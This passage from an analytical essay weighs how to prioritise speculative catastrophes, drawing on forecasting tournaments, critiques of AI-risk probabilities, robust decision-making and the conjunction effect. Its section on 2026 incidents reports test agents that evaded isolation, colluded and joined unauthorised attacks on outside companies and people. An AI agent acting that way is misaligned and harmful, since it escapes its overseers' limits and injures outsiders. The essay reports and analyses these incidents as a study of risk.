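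Kent's preferred remedy was for people without a stake in an experiment to agree on acceptable limits well before it began. The basis for a limit matters as well as its timing, as a famous early example shows. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a figure, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton had made it up.

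### Dangers that everyone must survive

The formula for the value of a precaution treats each danger separately, which is a problem for the largest ones. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, conventional cost-benefit analysis can fail for global disasters because protection against one changes how much people are willing to pay for protection against another. The interaction is strongest with extinction, since people gain little from escaping a pandemic if they then die in a nuclear war.

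Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, worked out how to divide a budget in this situation. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is a product:

*S* = (*s*₁ + *a*₁*v*₁) × (*s*₂ + *a*₂*v*₂) × … × (*sₙ* + *aₙvₙ*)

For each risk, *s* is the chance of surviving it with no extra spending, *v* is the amount spent on it, and *a* is its "addressability", the chance of survival that each unit of money adds. The overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk, so proportional improvements matter more than absolute ones. Suppose the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4 per cent and 40 per cent. Raising the first to 9 per cent gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent, while raising the second to 80 per cent gives 3.2 per cent.

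The best way to divide the money depends on the ratio *s* ÷ *a* for each risk. The lower the ratio, the larger the percentage by which a given sum raises the chance of survival. Money should go to the risk with the lowest ratio until spending has raised that ratio to match the next lowest, and then be divided between the two.

For example, a budget of $100 million might be divided among three hypothetical risks. People have a 30 per cent chance of surviving the first and a 40 per cent chance of surviving the second, and spending the whole budget on either would add 50 percentage points. They have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the third, and spending the whole budget on it would add 5 points. The best division is $60 million for the first, $40 million for the second and nothing for the third, which raises the chance of surviving all three from 10.8 to 32.4 per cent. An even split raises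 it to only 24.2 per cent.

To find out how people handle such choices, Elga and colleagues asked volunteers to imagine running an organisation for reducing existential risk. In each problem, participants divided $100 million among three risks to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would occur. They knew the probability of each disaster and how far the money would reduce it. The results cover 2,072 Americans who passed a check on attention and understanding.

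Participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but too little to the risks people were least likely to survive. A second experiment described the same problems in terms of survival instead of disaster, and one version also stated the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. Neither change improved the answers. In the version that stated the factors, 59 per cent of participants failed the check, compared with about a third in the others.

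These participants had exact probabilities, which no real planner has, and still divided the money badly, so better forecasts would not be enough for good rankings. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time.

It is less clear how far the results apply to real budgets. The participants were members of the public, and the experiment assumed that the last million dollars does as much good as the first. In practice returns usually diminish, which is a good reason to spread money more widely. Neglecting low survival chances also matters less when all the risks are small. With yearly survival chances of 99.9 and 95 per cent, taking *s* into account changes the comparison by only about 5 per cent, so the simpler formula is nearly right. The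 difference becomes important if a catastrophe is likely or the planner considers a whole century.

### Testing plans against many futures

In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, researchers at the RAND Corporation argued about computer simulations of combat. Those who distrusted the simulations challenged their colleagues to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions nobody could trust.

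One answer from these debates is *robust decision-making*, the alternative to "predict-then-act" analysis. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked for a Southern California water agency whose 2005 long-range plan had ignored climate change.

The agency's managers and the people it served first listed their goals, their options and what they were unsure about, such as rainfall, the price of imported water and the success of a recycling scheme. Analysts then ran the plan through 200 simulated futures. They counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of the 200.

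The next step was to find what the failures had in common. Costs were high when three conditions, each of which did little damage alone, occurred together: precipitation dropped by at least 10 per cent, the share of it that soaked into the ground dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than the agency expected.

Finally, the analysts compared revised plans. Keeping the original plan but checking supply against demand every five years, and correcting any growing gap, cut failures to about 30. Making every proposed improvement at once would have removed nearly all of them but been the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose regular checks together with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Even customers who doubted that the climate was changing supported this plan, since they did not have to agree on how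 likely a drier future was.

A second case, on terrorism insurance, also has a threshold, much like the one for dangers A and B. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. When the scheme came up for renewal in 2007, Congress wanted to know whether it would save taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack that caused more than $40 billion of losses, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would choose to pay. The scheme saved money over most of the range. Government analysts had reached the opposite conclusion because they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners. Members of Congress had to judge which side of the threshold the country was on, but they could do so without settling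 on one probability of a large attack.

In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. But analysts bring probability back in when they choose the futures and decide how much each should count. If the water study had included another hundred wet futures in which the 2005 plan succeeded, the failure rate would have fallen from 120 in 200 to 120 in 300 without any change in the plan or the climate.

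In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) press this objection. To say that a plan does well in most futures, an analyst needs a way to measure how many futures there are. A simple count works like a probability distribution in which every future is equally likely, so the method may be "smuggling in probabilities via the backdoor". They consider a possible reply for analysts who count probability distributions instead, which is that the count is not itself a probability if no single distribution in the set is the correct one. The reply does not help analysts who count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

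Each pair of probabilities within the ranges for dangers A and B is one possible case. If an analyst spaces the cases evenly, B's programme is better in about 6 per cent of them. If the analyst spaces them on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts as much as the step from 0.5 to 1 per cent, B's programme is better in about 11 per cent. The ranges alone give no reason to prefer either spacing, though evidence about A or B could. A's programme is better in most cases under both spacings, so a planner could accept that result without choosing between them. In a closer contest, the choice of spacing might change which programme is better in most cases.

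Analysts can avoid counting by looking at *regret*, which is how much less an option achieves in a given future than the best option would have. Choosing A's programme could lose at most 1,500 expected lives a year, if A is at its least likely and B at its most likely, while choosing B's could lose as many as 9,500. A planner who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would therefore choose A's.

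This rule needs no weights, but it depends heavily on where the ranges end. If the top of B's range were 25 per cent instead of 5, the largest regret from choosing A's programme would be 11,500 expected lives a year, and the planner should switch to B's. An analyst who ends B's range at 5 per cent has already judged 25 per cent too unlikely to plan for.

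## The objection that the probabilities have no basis

The ranges of probability for dangers A and B were given. A real planner has to find a basis for such ranges, and critics doubt that one exists for some dangers.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this objection to estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. They object to governments acting on such estimates, but do not object to them as an academic exercise or as a guide to a company's private decisions. Any society would treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a few decades as a top priority, so a government given that figure needs to know where it came from.

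### Frequencies, theories and guesses

A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, to a theory or to personal judgement. Insurers use past cases when they estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the *reference class*. No reference class is uniquely correct, since an insurer could group drivers by city, age or type of car, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20 per cent or so. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock observed that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

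Narayanan and Kapoor think that every available reference class is useless for estimating the probability of extinction caused by AI. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main things forecasters are unsure about.

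A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Sherlock Holmes put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he had worked out that the man was searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor allow asteroids as the one real exception of this kind among the existential risks. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and analysts use the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. From nuclear weapons test data and a few assumptions from physics, they can also work out how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's harvests.

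A long record of small events is not enough to estimate the chance of a catastrophe unless the underlying physics is also known. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal took a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, whose death tolls follow a regular curve, and extended the curve to a death toll equal to the whole human population. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years, an estimate titotal advises readers not to take very seriously. The curve fits the data over three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it over seven more. A slight bend in the curve would make the estimate a thousand times smaller. The slope also changed a good deal within the fifty years, as one would expect when weapons and policing change, whereas the laws that govern asteroids stay the same.

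Theories of AI risk are much weaker than either. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming it would need about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far less well supported than anything in the asteroid calculation. It also has no bearing on whether people would lose control of such an AI.

That leaves personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". Kaplan and Garrick's numbered coupons can define what such a number means, but a forecaster still needs cases or a theory to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that calling the number subjective merely excuses the forecaster from explaining it.

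The lack of an explanation matters because people have to obey a government's policies, whereas they can ignore a tipster's odds for the Kentucky Derby. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting "open" AI models, which anyone can download and modify. A restriction would burden the companies and users who benefit from these models, and they could fairly ask why it was imposed. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the liberal principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

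### Why a good record is weak evidence

A forecaster with no theory might point to a record of accurate forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster about an alien landing. They add that even a very long record would hardly reveal that a forecaster tends to exaggerate small risks.

The two usual rules for scoring forecasts are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

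Suppose forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always states it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never states a probability below 1 per cent, and so gives 1 per cent to an event with a true probability of one in a million. The two answer different sets of questions, and in both sets the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. To be 95 per cent sure that F scores better, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic rule and around a trillion under the Brier rule.

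The numbers are so large because G's habit rarely matters and costs little when it does. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below it. On those events G loses an average of about ε/4 points under the logarithmic rule and ε²/3 under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is therefore:

logarithmic: ε × ε/4 = 0.000025

Brier: ε × ε²/3 ≈ 0.0000003

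Chance has a much larger effect on the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so after *N* forecasts chance moves the average by about √(0.1/*N*). This falls below F's advantage only when *N* is on the order of 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule, which gives the two figures.

They conclude that a systematic exaggeration of small risks is undetectable in practice, but this depends on F and G answering different questions. If both answered the same questions, they would agree on 99 in 100, and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if the judge asked only about events with a true probability below 1 per cent. Determined tournament organisers could manage that. But they would have to find a thousand rare events similar enough to human extinction that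 skill at predicting those events would carry over to predicting extinction, so the main obstacle here is again the lack of a reference class.

The logarithmic rule penalises severe underestimates heavily, and a forecaster who gives no chance to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that unsure forecasters will lean towards the high end of their range. They explain in a note that, more exactly, the rule rewards forecasters for stating the mean of the range. A forecaster who considers one in a million and 1 per cent equally plausible should state about 0.5 per cent. They regard this as a possible source of inflated estimates, but the mean is also what a planner needs to calculate an expected loss.

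### A tournament on extinction

The largest test of expert judgement on these questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the organisers recruited specialists in the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, before the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round. Nobody could be paid after an extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would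 say.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

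The medians hide wide disagreement within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put extinction by AI at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter at 0.25 per cent or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or less, and the lowest quarter gave figures too close to zero to distinguish from it on the published graph.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in months of argument. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because there is less risk of embarrassment when the answer is decades away. The people most worried about AI did make extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Some participants instead blamed the format. One recalled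 that replies to written comments often took more than a week, by which time the original reasoning had been forgotten.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Just over half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

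The result most damaging to the probabilities came from a survey that accompanied the tournament. When the organisers asked 912 college graduates for a percentage, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent. In a follow-up, they first gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2 per cent to 1 in 30 million. An employee of the institute expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters much less, since they had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. But even a small fraction of the effect on the public would be larger than the eightfold difference between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

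Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four such measures of progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent and the experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

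Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if any estimates of AI risk deserved weight, they should be the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts'. So far, the experts have been less wrong than the superforecasters on questions about AI. But forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions barely correlated with their estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not help a government choose between the experts' 3 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

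### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters every month. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from May and June of that year that are conditional on how fast AI advances. The median expert gives a 2 per cent chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Splitting the question in this way is useful because it separates the speed of progress, which evidence can settle within a few years, from the part that evidence cannot settle that soon.

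Panel members do respond to evidence about the first part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 of them rated, twice and nine months apart, how much AI will change society by 2040. On a ten-level scale, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 of a level and the experts' by 0.20. They may still be updating too slowly. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. One model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

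A panel that used a different method gave much more alarming answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer a survey over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the others' answers and reasons. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity.

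The Delphi study's figures are hard to reconcile with the standing panel's, so asking more experts has not brought the estimates together. The standing panel's median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and put a quarter of that chance, or roughly 16 per cent, before 2031. If the eighteen risks in the Delphi study were independent, a 10 per cent chance of each would mean an 85 per cent chance of at least one by 2030. The two panels can agree only if most of the eighteen are different descriptions of the same few disasters.

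### Probabilities as statements that can be wrong

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament paper, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor soon after their essay appeared. She argued that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in words that are harder to check. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor describe policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible" and say that restricting AI would increase the danger. Hickman asked what level of risk counts as negligible and how much the restrictions would increase the danger.

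Forecasters who give a number can also be held to it, because anyone can look back and see who was right and when they changed their minds. This is difficult with phrases such as "a distinct possibility". Hickman's example was the Russian invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34 per cent. They raised it to 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while well-known publications were still predicting that Russia would not invade.

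This is a strong argument for forecasting wars and elections, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because nobody will ever score that forecast. Hickman suggested placing less trust in the long-run forecasts of people who are consistently wrong about AI in the short run. That was a reasonable hope in 2024, but the tournament's results since then have not supported it. Her better point is that a person who states in advance that a certain kind of cyberattack would raise their estimate tenfold has told a government what to look out for, even if the original estimate was a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this, since they too favour forecasts of AI's capabilities and economic effects.

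Another reply is that an unreliable estimate of a risk is no evidence that the risk is small. A reader commenting on the essay asked how, if nobody can know the odds, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. The reader also suggested that a sensible policy should work even if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly anticipated the question. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, and say they would examine low estimates just as closely if someone used them to justify restrictions. This rule is defensible for bans and licences but works less well for budgets, because a government that chooses to spend money on pandemics rather than AI also needs a reason for that choice. Taxpayers fund both programmes, and neglecting either danger could kill people.

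A second reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. The value of a precaution depends on how much harm it would avert, so a planner has to know what the risk would be without it. For asteroids this is simple, because human activity doesn't affect how often they approach. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable to satisfy customers, and an estimate of extinction risk "without safety work" describes a situation nobody expects. Two forecasters who both put the risk at 3 per cent may be assuming very different amounts of precaution.

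### Better methods and what they cost

Before Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, researchers on catastrophic risk had criticised their own field's numbers. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of hazard. Nearly half of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an argument.

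They also found that estimates based on historical data can still disagree. Two groups had estimated the chance that experiments on more dangerous strains of influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and safety measures then fail to contain the virus. Their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues rated ten methods by four criteria, and stressed that the ratings were informal. Six of the ten appear here.

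| Method | Ease of use | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | High | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
| Extrapolation from past events | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Survey of experts | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Low | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network (a map of linked causes with a probability for each link) | Low | Medium to high | High | Medium |
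| Adapting a large scientific model | Very low | High | High | High |

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute pointed out that in these ratings, the easier a method is to use, the poorer its results. Good estimates therefore take time and money, so an analyst should first ask whether a decision depends on the number. Baum added that decision-makers often care more about what they can learn from the analysis than about the final figure.

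In their reply, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted the trade-off but maintained that the field could still improve with little effort. Their original article gives several examples. Researchers can state their reasoning and how uncertain they are with almost no effort, but many did neither, which Beard, Rowe and Fox attributed to a fear that admitting doubt would make them less credible. In one study, a single hour of training in probability noticeably improved people's forecasts.

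Baum and his critics disagree more seriously about whether the numbers are needed at all. Beard and colleagues hold that nobody can set priorities among existential risks without quantifying them, which contradicts the third premise of the prioritisation argument. Baum thinks only some decisions require a probability. He is right about choices between measures against the same danger, but Beard and colleagues have the better case about choices between dangers, even if a break-even comparison is enough.

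Their article recommended structured discussion for AI, and the 2026 Delphi study used it on a large scale. This was an improvement, because participants had to read one another's reasons. But a better way of combining opinions does not supply the past cases or the theory that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing.

### The incidents of 2026

Some relevant cases have appeared since 2024. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in July in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company. *Incident Report* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an AISI test in the same month in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and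 organisations.

Until recently, people knew of such conduct mainly from scenarios. The incidents support the claim that AI agents can evade their limits, cooperate without permission and harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned task. They also weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because forecasters now have the beginnings of a reference class for estimating how often agents will do such things.

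The incidents are much less useful for estimating the probability of extinction. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute paper, Baum splits the probability of an existential catastrophe into the probability of an initial event and the probability that civilisation collapses, or worse, if the event occurs. The incidents are evidence only about the first factor, and only for small versions of the initial event. The agents that METR studied seem to have acted mainly to find out how their test was scored. Whether such behaviour could ever grow into something that people could not stop is part of the second factor, for which there are still no cases. titotal could not reliably estimate the probability of extinction even from 13,000 terrorist attacks, and AI has produced far fewer incidents.

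It is also unclear how closely the tests resemble ordinary use. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the British testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. In August the testers did not yet know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. In October AISI published a further investigation into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised attack. Whatever the reason, a test under such permissive conditions does not measure how often agents would attempt such attacks under normal safeguards.

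### Cheap and costly precautions

The damage this objection does to the prioritisation argument depends on how expensive a precaution is and what else the resources could be used for. Suppose that a duty to report serious AI incidents would be justified if the chance of extinction by 2100 were above 1 in 10,000, and a long halt to AI development only if it were above 2 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts of both the experts and the superforecasters were well above the first threshold. Only the experts' median was above the second, and at least three quarters of the superforecasters were below it. A planner could therefore defend the reporting duty to almost anyone who took part, but the case for the halt would depend on which group the planner believed.

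Neither comparison will persuade someone who thinks all these numbers are baseless. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the need for such numbers by recommending policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Lempert and colleagues look for something similar when they test a plan against many futures. Critics and defenders of catastrophe scenarios can agree on such policies without settling any probability.

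The agreement weakens the prioritisation argument. If incident reporting is worth having because of ordinary fraud and software failures, then the extinction scenario is not what justifies it. The scenario may still improve the design of the reporting system, for example by suggesting that companies should report agents that evade their limits even when nobody has lost money. But without a probability, it cannot justify spending more than the ordinary harms would warrant.

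Yet people who say that a catastrophe deserves higher priority usually want that extra spending. To justify it, they need grounds for thinking that the catastrophe's probability is above some threshold. The AI experts' upper-quartile estimate is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower-quartile estimate, and the threshold for many expensive measures will fall between the two. For those measures, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection stands, and leaving the probability unstated does not answer it.

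## The objection that imagined disasters distort attention

Critics argue that imagined disasters take up more attention than they deserve. A researcher who describes a disaster without estimating its probability still asks people to spend time on it that they could spend on something else, so the objection applies even if a scenario is not a forecast. The objection also starts from the first premise of the prioritisation argument, that resources are limited, and extends it to the attention of the people who allocate them.

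### From "if" to "then"

In the mid-2000s, ethicists were debating whether people would have a right to brain implants that improved their memory, or to treatments that made them immortal. Enthusiasts expected both from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic and molecular scale. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that these debates shared a mistake. Writers typically began a sentence with a technology that might conceivably exist one day, but by the end they were treating it as inevitable and saying that a problem it raised needed attention now.

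In one of his examples, doctors who could stop people from ageing would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. The hypothetical question is fair, but in its shortened form it becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. That claim creates a duty to support the research, however remote its success.

Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource that speculation wastes. Ethicists discussed machines that could read thoughts, but paid much less attention to the disturbing effects on some patients' moods of deep brain electrodes, which surgeons were already using to treat tremors and depression. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, added that ethicists who debate a technology make it seem more credible, which is one reason its most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate.

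The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculative cases, scientists would have no ethical guidance on where their work should lead, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She called speculation a red herring and argued that people should direct their attention to whatever is most valuable, which need not be what is happening now or what is most likely to happen. As ordinary cost-benefit analysis implies, an unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be bad enough.

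Others defended early reflection by arguing that raising an irrelevant concern is less harmful than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this argument leaves out the other questions the same people could have studied.

For catastrophes, Roache's rule is better than one based on credibility. A planner who considered only likely events would make the opposite mistake to one who ranked dangers by harm alone, and would often choose the programme against danger B when the programme against danger A would save more lives. But her rule needs a probability, because severity alone cannot show whether an outcome deserves a year of an ethicist's time. Her reply therefore defends speculation, but not the claim that scenarios don't need forecasts.

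Nordmann's judgement of what was credible also now looks wrong in one important case. Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence was making a big assumption, and should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann called the prospect "incredible" and objected that being unable to rule something out is not a sufficient reason to take it seriously. His objection is logically sound, but AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and a year later AI agents attacked an outside company during a test. Ethicists who took his advice in 2007 would have ignored the subject when they had the most time to prepare.

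His objection does not apply to every scenario. He exempted global warming, because politicians and the public had first asked whether the trend was real. He also welcomed openly fictional cases that philosophers learn from without believing, such as Descartes' demon, who deceives people about everything they perceive. A researcher can therefore use an improbable disaster to explore how a society might fail, as long as they treat it as hypothetical. The difficulty comes when someone uses the scenario to ask for money, because real money would then be spent on a hypothetical disaster.

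Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to check how plausible a promised technology was before discussing its consequences, and noted that few institutions had an incentive to check. The criticism has been influential. According to *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, most developers of the leading methods for studying possible futures accept that early reflection can become speculative, but still think the futures are worth studying.

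### Why detail persuades

Readers who remember that a disaster is hypothetical may still overestimate its probability because the story is detailed. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in July 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension of relations. Everyone used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

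The table shows the results alongside those of two similar comparisons. The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The people who answered the flood question were students.

| Event in 1983 | Average estimate | With an added cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
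| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood | 3.1% |

In each row, the longer description received the higher estimate, although it cannot be the more probable one. Any year with both an invasion and a suspension is also a year with a suspension. This error is known as the conjunction effect, after the rule of probability that it breaks:

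*P*(invasion and suspension) = *P*(invasion) × *P*(suspension, if there is an invasion)

The last factor may be large, because an invasion would give the Americans an obvious reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from this factor and do not lower it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is.

The same multiplication applies to every detail a writer adds. If a scenario has five details, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is about 33 per cent. With ten such details, it is about 11 per cent. Yet the tenth detail may make the whole story coherent, and therefore more convincing to readers.

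The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps the first group had not thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14 per cent was too low and the second group had learned something from the longer description. If so, the experiment partly supports the use of scenarios, since it shows that even professionals overlook ways an event could happen.

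This explanation does not cover all of Tversky and Kahneman's findings. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. The second group is part of the first, but 65 per cent of the students gave it a higher figure, even though each of them saw both questions. Only 25 per cent made this error when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11 per cent when they also estimated how many of the men were over 55. A planner can borrow this method by asking how often any severe flood occurs, and then how many of those floods would follow the scenario. The method is harder to use for an unprecedented disaster, because there is no set of similar cases to consider.

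Defenders of scenarios can reply that planners need the detail. "A severe flood somewhere in New York" is more probable than any particular storm surge, but the subway's staff could not have used that description to decide which tunnels to clear. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible. They objected only to using them as the main way of judging probability.

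The reply therefore works for designing a precaution but not for deciding how much the danger matters. Even in design, a planner has to check the precaution against events that differ from the scenario. Suppose that one severe flood in ten follows the published scenario and that all severe floods do equal damage. A barrier that halves the damage in floods that follow the scenario, but does nothing in the others, averts 5 per cent of the total damage. Pumps that reduce the damage in every flood by 10 per cent avert twice as much, but a planner who has read only the published scenario will prefer the barrier.

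### Worst cases in climate research

Someone who says that worst-case scenarios crowd out more likely concerns needs to show how much attention each receives. In 2022 two groups of climate researchers tried to do this and reached opposite conclusions.

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers had neglected the possibility of climate change leading to the collapse of societies worldwide or even to human extinction. It defined extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had noted that few studies estimated the worldwide effects of so much warming. Researchers who used software to count mentions of temperatures in IPCC reports found that warming of 3 °C and above received less coverage than its likelihood warranted, and that coverage had shifted over time towards 2 °C and below. Kemp and colleagues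 blamed the neglect on the targets in the Paris Agreement, the difficulty of complex risk assessments and scientists' culture of trying to "err on the side of least drama".

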